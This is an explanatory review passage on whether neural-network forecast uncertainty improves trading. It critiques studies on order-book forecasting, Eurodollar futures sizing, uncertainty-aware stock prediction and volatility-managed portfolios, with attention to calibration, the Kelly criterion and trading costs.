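Three studies tested whether investors can use a network's uncertainty to make better trades or forecasts. In *BDLOB*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018) forecast short-term price movements from limit order books, which list the waiting offers to buy and sell a share. They used more than 134 million quotes from 2017 for Lloyds, Barclays, Tesco, BT and Vodafone. They trained the network on the first six months and tested it on the last three.

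The network gave probabilities for a rise, a fall and no change. Zhang and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs, averaged the probabilities, and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The program opened a position if the probability of a rise or a fall was above 0.7. It traded 1.5 times the normal amount when entropy was below 0.1 and half the normal amount when entropy was above 0.9. It closed positions only when entropy was below 0.9.

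This strategy earned the most per share traded, with about the same risk as strategies that ignored entropy. How much the sizing contributed is unclear. If entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, it can't exceed 0.82 once one outcome has a probability above 0.7, so the program could never have halved a new position. With base-2 logarithms, it could have. The strategy also differed from the others in how it closed positions, and Zhang and colleagues found that profits depended little on the 0.1 threshold. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the rule for closing positions.

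The study did not check whether forecasts assigned a probability of 70% were right 70% of the time. The profits could not show this either, because if the network had assigned 90% wherever it assigned 70%, a threshold of 0.9 would have selected the same trades as a threshold of 0.7. The test shows only whether the network can rank its forecasts by reliability. The simulation also assumed trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, with no costs, which is realistic only for firms that already make markets in these shares.

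### Sizing futures trades

*Investment sizing with deep learning prediction uncertainties for high-frequency Eurodollar futures trading* (Spears, Zohren and Roberts, 2020) used the size of the uncertainty as well as its rank. Eurodollar futures were contracts on future US dollar interest rates. The networks forecast the next small change in nine contracts during 2018, and the test covered the last five months of the year. Each network output a mean and a noise variance, and the spread of 30 dropout runs gave the model uncertainty.

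The program traded if the predicted change was at least 0.1 basis points (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points), and sized each trade as the predicted mean divided by the predicted variance. This is the Kelly formula, but Spears and colleagues derived it by maximising the Sharpe ratio. The table compares Sharpe ratios over the five months. "Separate" networks predicted only a variance for each contract, while "joint" networks also predicted how the contracts' errors move together.

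| Network | All trades equal | Sized by recent volatility | Sized by predicted noise | Sized by noise and model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layers, separate | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Plain layers, joint | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Convolutions and LSTM, separate | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Convolutions and LSTM, joint | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

Sizing trades by the network's full uncertainty raised the Sharpe ratio by 3% to 12% compared with trades of equal size. Most of this gain came from the predicted noise, and model uncertainty changed the ratio by at most 0.03. Sizing trades by recent volatility usually did worse than keeping them equal.

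The improvement was not consistent from month to month. Across the four networks and five months, full sizing beat equal trades 11 times, lost 8 times and tied once. Spears and colleagues report no significance test.

Every strategy plotted in the paper lost money at a trading cost of 0.06 basis points per unit traded. The typical gap between the buying and selling prices was 0.5 basis points, and an ordinary trader would pay about half of that, or roughly four times the cost at which the strategies lost money. The paper suggests using the method within a larger business that is already trading for other reasons.

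This study does not adequately test calibration either. If every predicted standard deviation were half its correct value, all the trades would be four times as large, but the Sharpe ratio before costs would be the same because it depends on the relative widths of the forecasts, not their absolute widths. A Kelly investor with the same forecasts would lose money, because growth depends on the absolute width. Spears and colleagues plotted predicted against realised reward for risk and judged the models "somewhat sensibly calibrated", with worse results at the extremes, but they did not measure interval coverage.

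Understating uncertainty can be dangerous. A strategy based on model uncertainty alone was left out because the variance was sometimes close to zero, which made the trades unreasonably large.

A fairer test would keep the forecast means fixed and compare the growth of wealth, after costs, using the network's widths, recalibrated widths and a constant width. Keeping the widths fixed and replacing the means with a long-run average would then show how much the point forecasts are worth.

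### More accurate when more certain

In *Uncertainty Awareness for Predicting Noisy Stock Price Movements*, Lien, Lin and Wang (2022) forecast whether a share would rise or fall the next day. They removed training examples in which similar price histories had led to different outcomes, so that the network, without training on such cases, would show high uncertainty on them. The network made predictions at several depths, and disagreement between these predictions indicated uncertainty.

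| Test data | Accuracy, all forecasts | Accuracy, most certain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 88 stocks, October to December 2015 | 53.5% | 60.8% |
| 50 stocks, 2016 | 52.7% | 55.4% |

An existing network with dropout was less successful. On the 2015 data, its most certain forecasts were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for all its forecasts. The 60.8% accuracy is also less certain than one would expect from the number of stocks, because shares tend to rise and fall together and the test lasted only three months.

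Lien and colleagues showed that the network could pick out its better forecasts, but they didn't test calibration or trading. Their result is useful to someone who wants to trade less often. To decide how much to stake, an investor also needs to know how good those forecasts are.

If an even-money bet wins with a probability of 60.8%, the Kelly stake is 0.608 − 0.392, or 21.6% of wealth, and wealth grows by about 2.4% per bet over many bets. If the network instead stated a probability of 80%, the investor would stake 60%, and wealth would shrink by about 7% per bet. Both probabilities make a win more likely than a loss, so the difference between growth and loss comes only from calibration.

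Directional accuracy remains a common measure in newer work. Ray reports that the ARTEMIS model predicted the right direction 65.0% of the time in a simulated market crash, the best result of the seven models tested. On real order-book data, where the target was volatility, it was right 45.8% of the time, less often than most of the other models. These percentages don't show how large the gains and losses would be, or whether a trader could have earned anything after costs.

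### Volatility-managed portfolios

A more direct test of the value of forecast width is to adjust only for volatility, without forecasting the mean. Johannes, Polson and Stroud (2002) did this for the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2000, updating their estimates as new data came in. A strategy based only on volatility had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market and than strategies that also tried to forecast the mean. Those strategies did badly because their estimates of expected returns were so uncertain.

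Alan Moreira and Tyler Muir brought the idea wide attention in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2017). Their strategy invests each month in inverse proportion to the previous month's variance. For the US stock market, it earned 4.9% a year more than its market exposure would explain, and combining it with the market raised the Sharpe ratio by about 25%. They found similar benefits for several other strategies, including momentum, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers. For the market, the gains remained after they subtracted estimated trading costs.

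The benefit depends on how expected returns change with volatility. The calm-and-turbulent market shows how much:

| Expected return on turbulent days | Growth from adjusting / growth from best fixed position |
|---|---|
| Same as on calm days | 2.1 |
| 3 times as high, in line with the standard deviation | 1.3 |
| 9 times as high, in line with the variance | 1.0 |

In the last row, expected return rises just enough with volatility to keep the Kelly position constant, so a perfect volatility forecast adds nothing. Moreira and Muir concluded that expected returns rise by less than this.

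In *On the Performance of Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2020), Scott Cederburg and colleagues tested volatility management on 103 equity strategies and found that the managed versions did not systematically beat the originals. Like Moreira and Muir, they found that the managed portfolios often had significant extra returns in a regression on the originals. But earning those returns requires holding the managed and original portfolios in the right proportions, which were known only after the fact. When Cederburg and colleagues chose the proportions from earlier data, the combination generally had a lower Sharpe ratio than the original portfolio alone.

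Their explanation was that the relation between the managed and original portfolios was unstable. The right mix of the two depends on their expected returns, so even a strategy built on forecasting volatility required estimates of mean returns, which are difficult to make.
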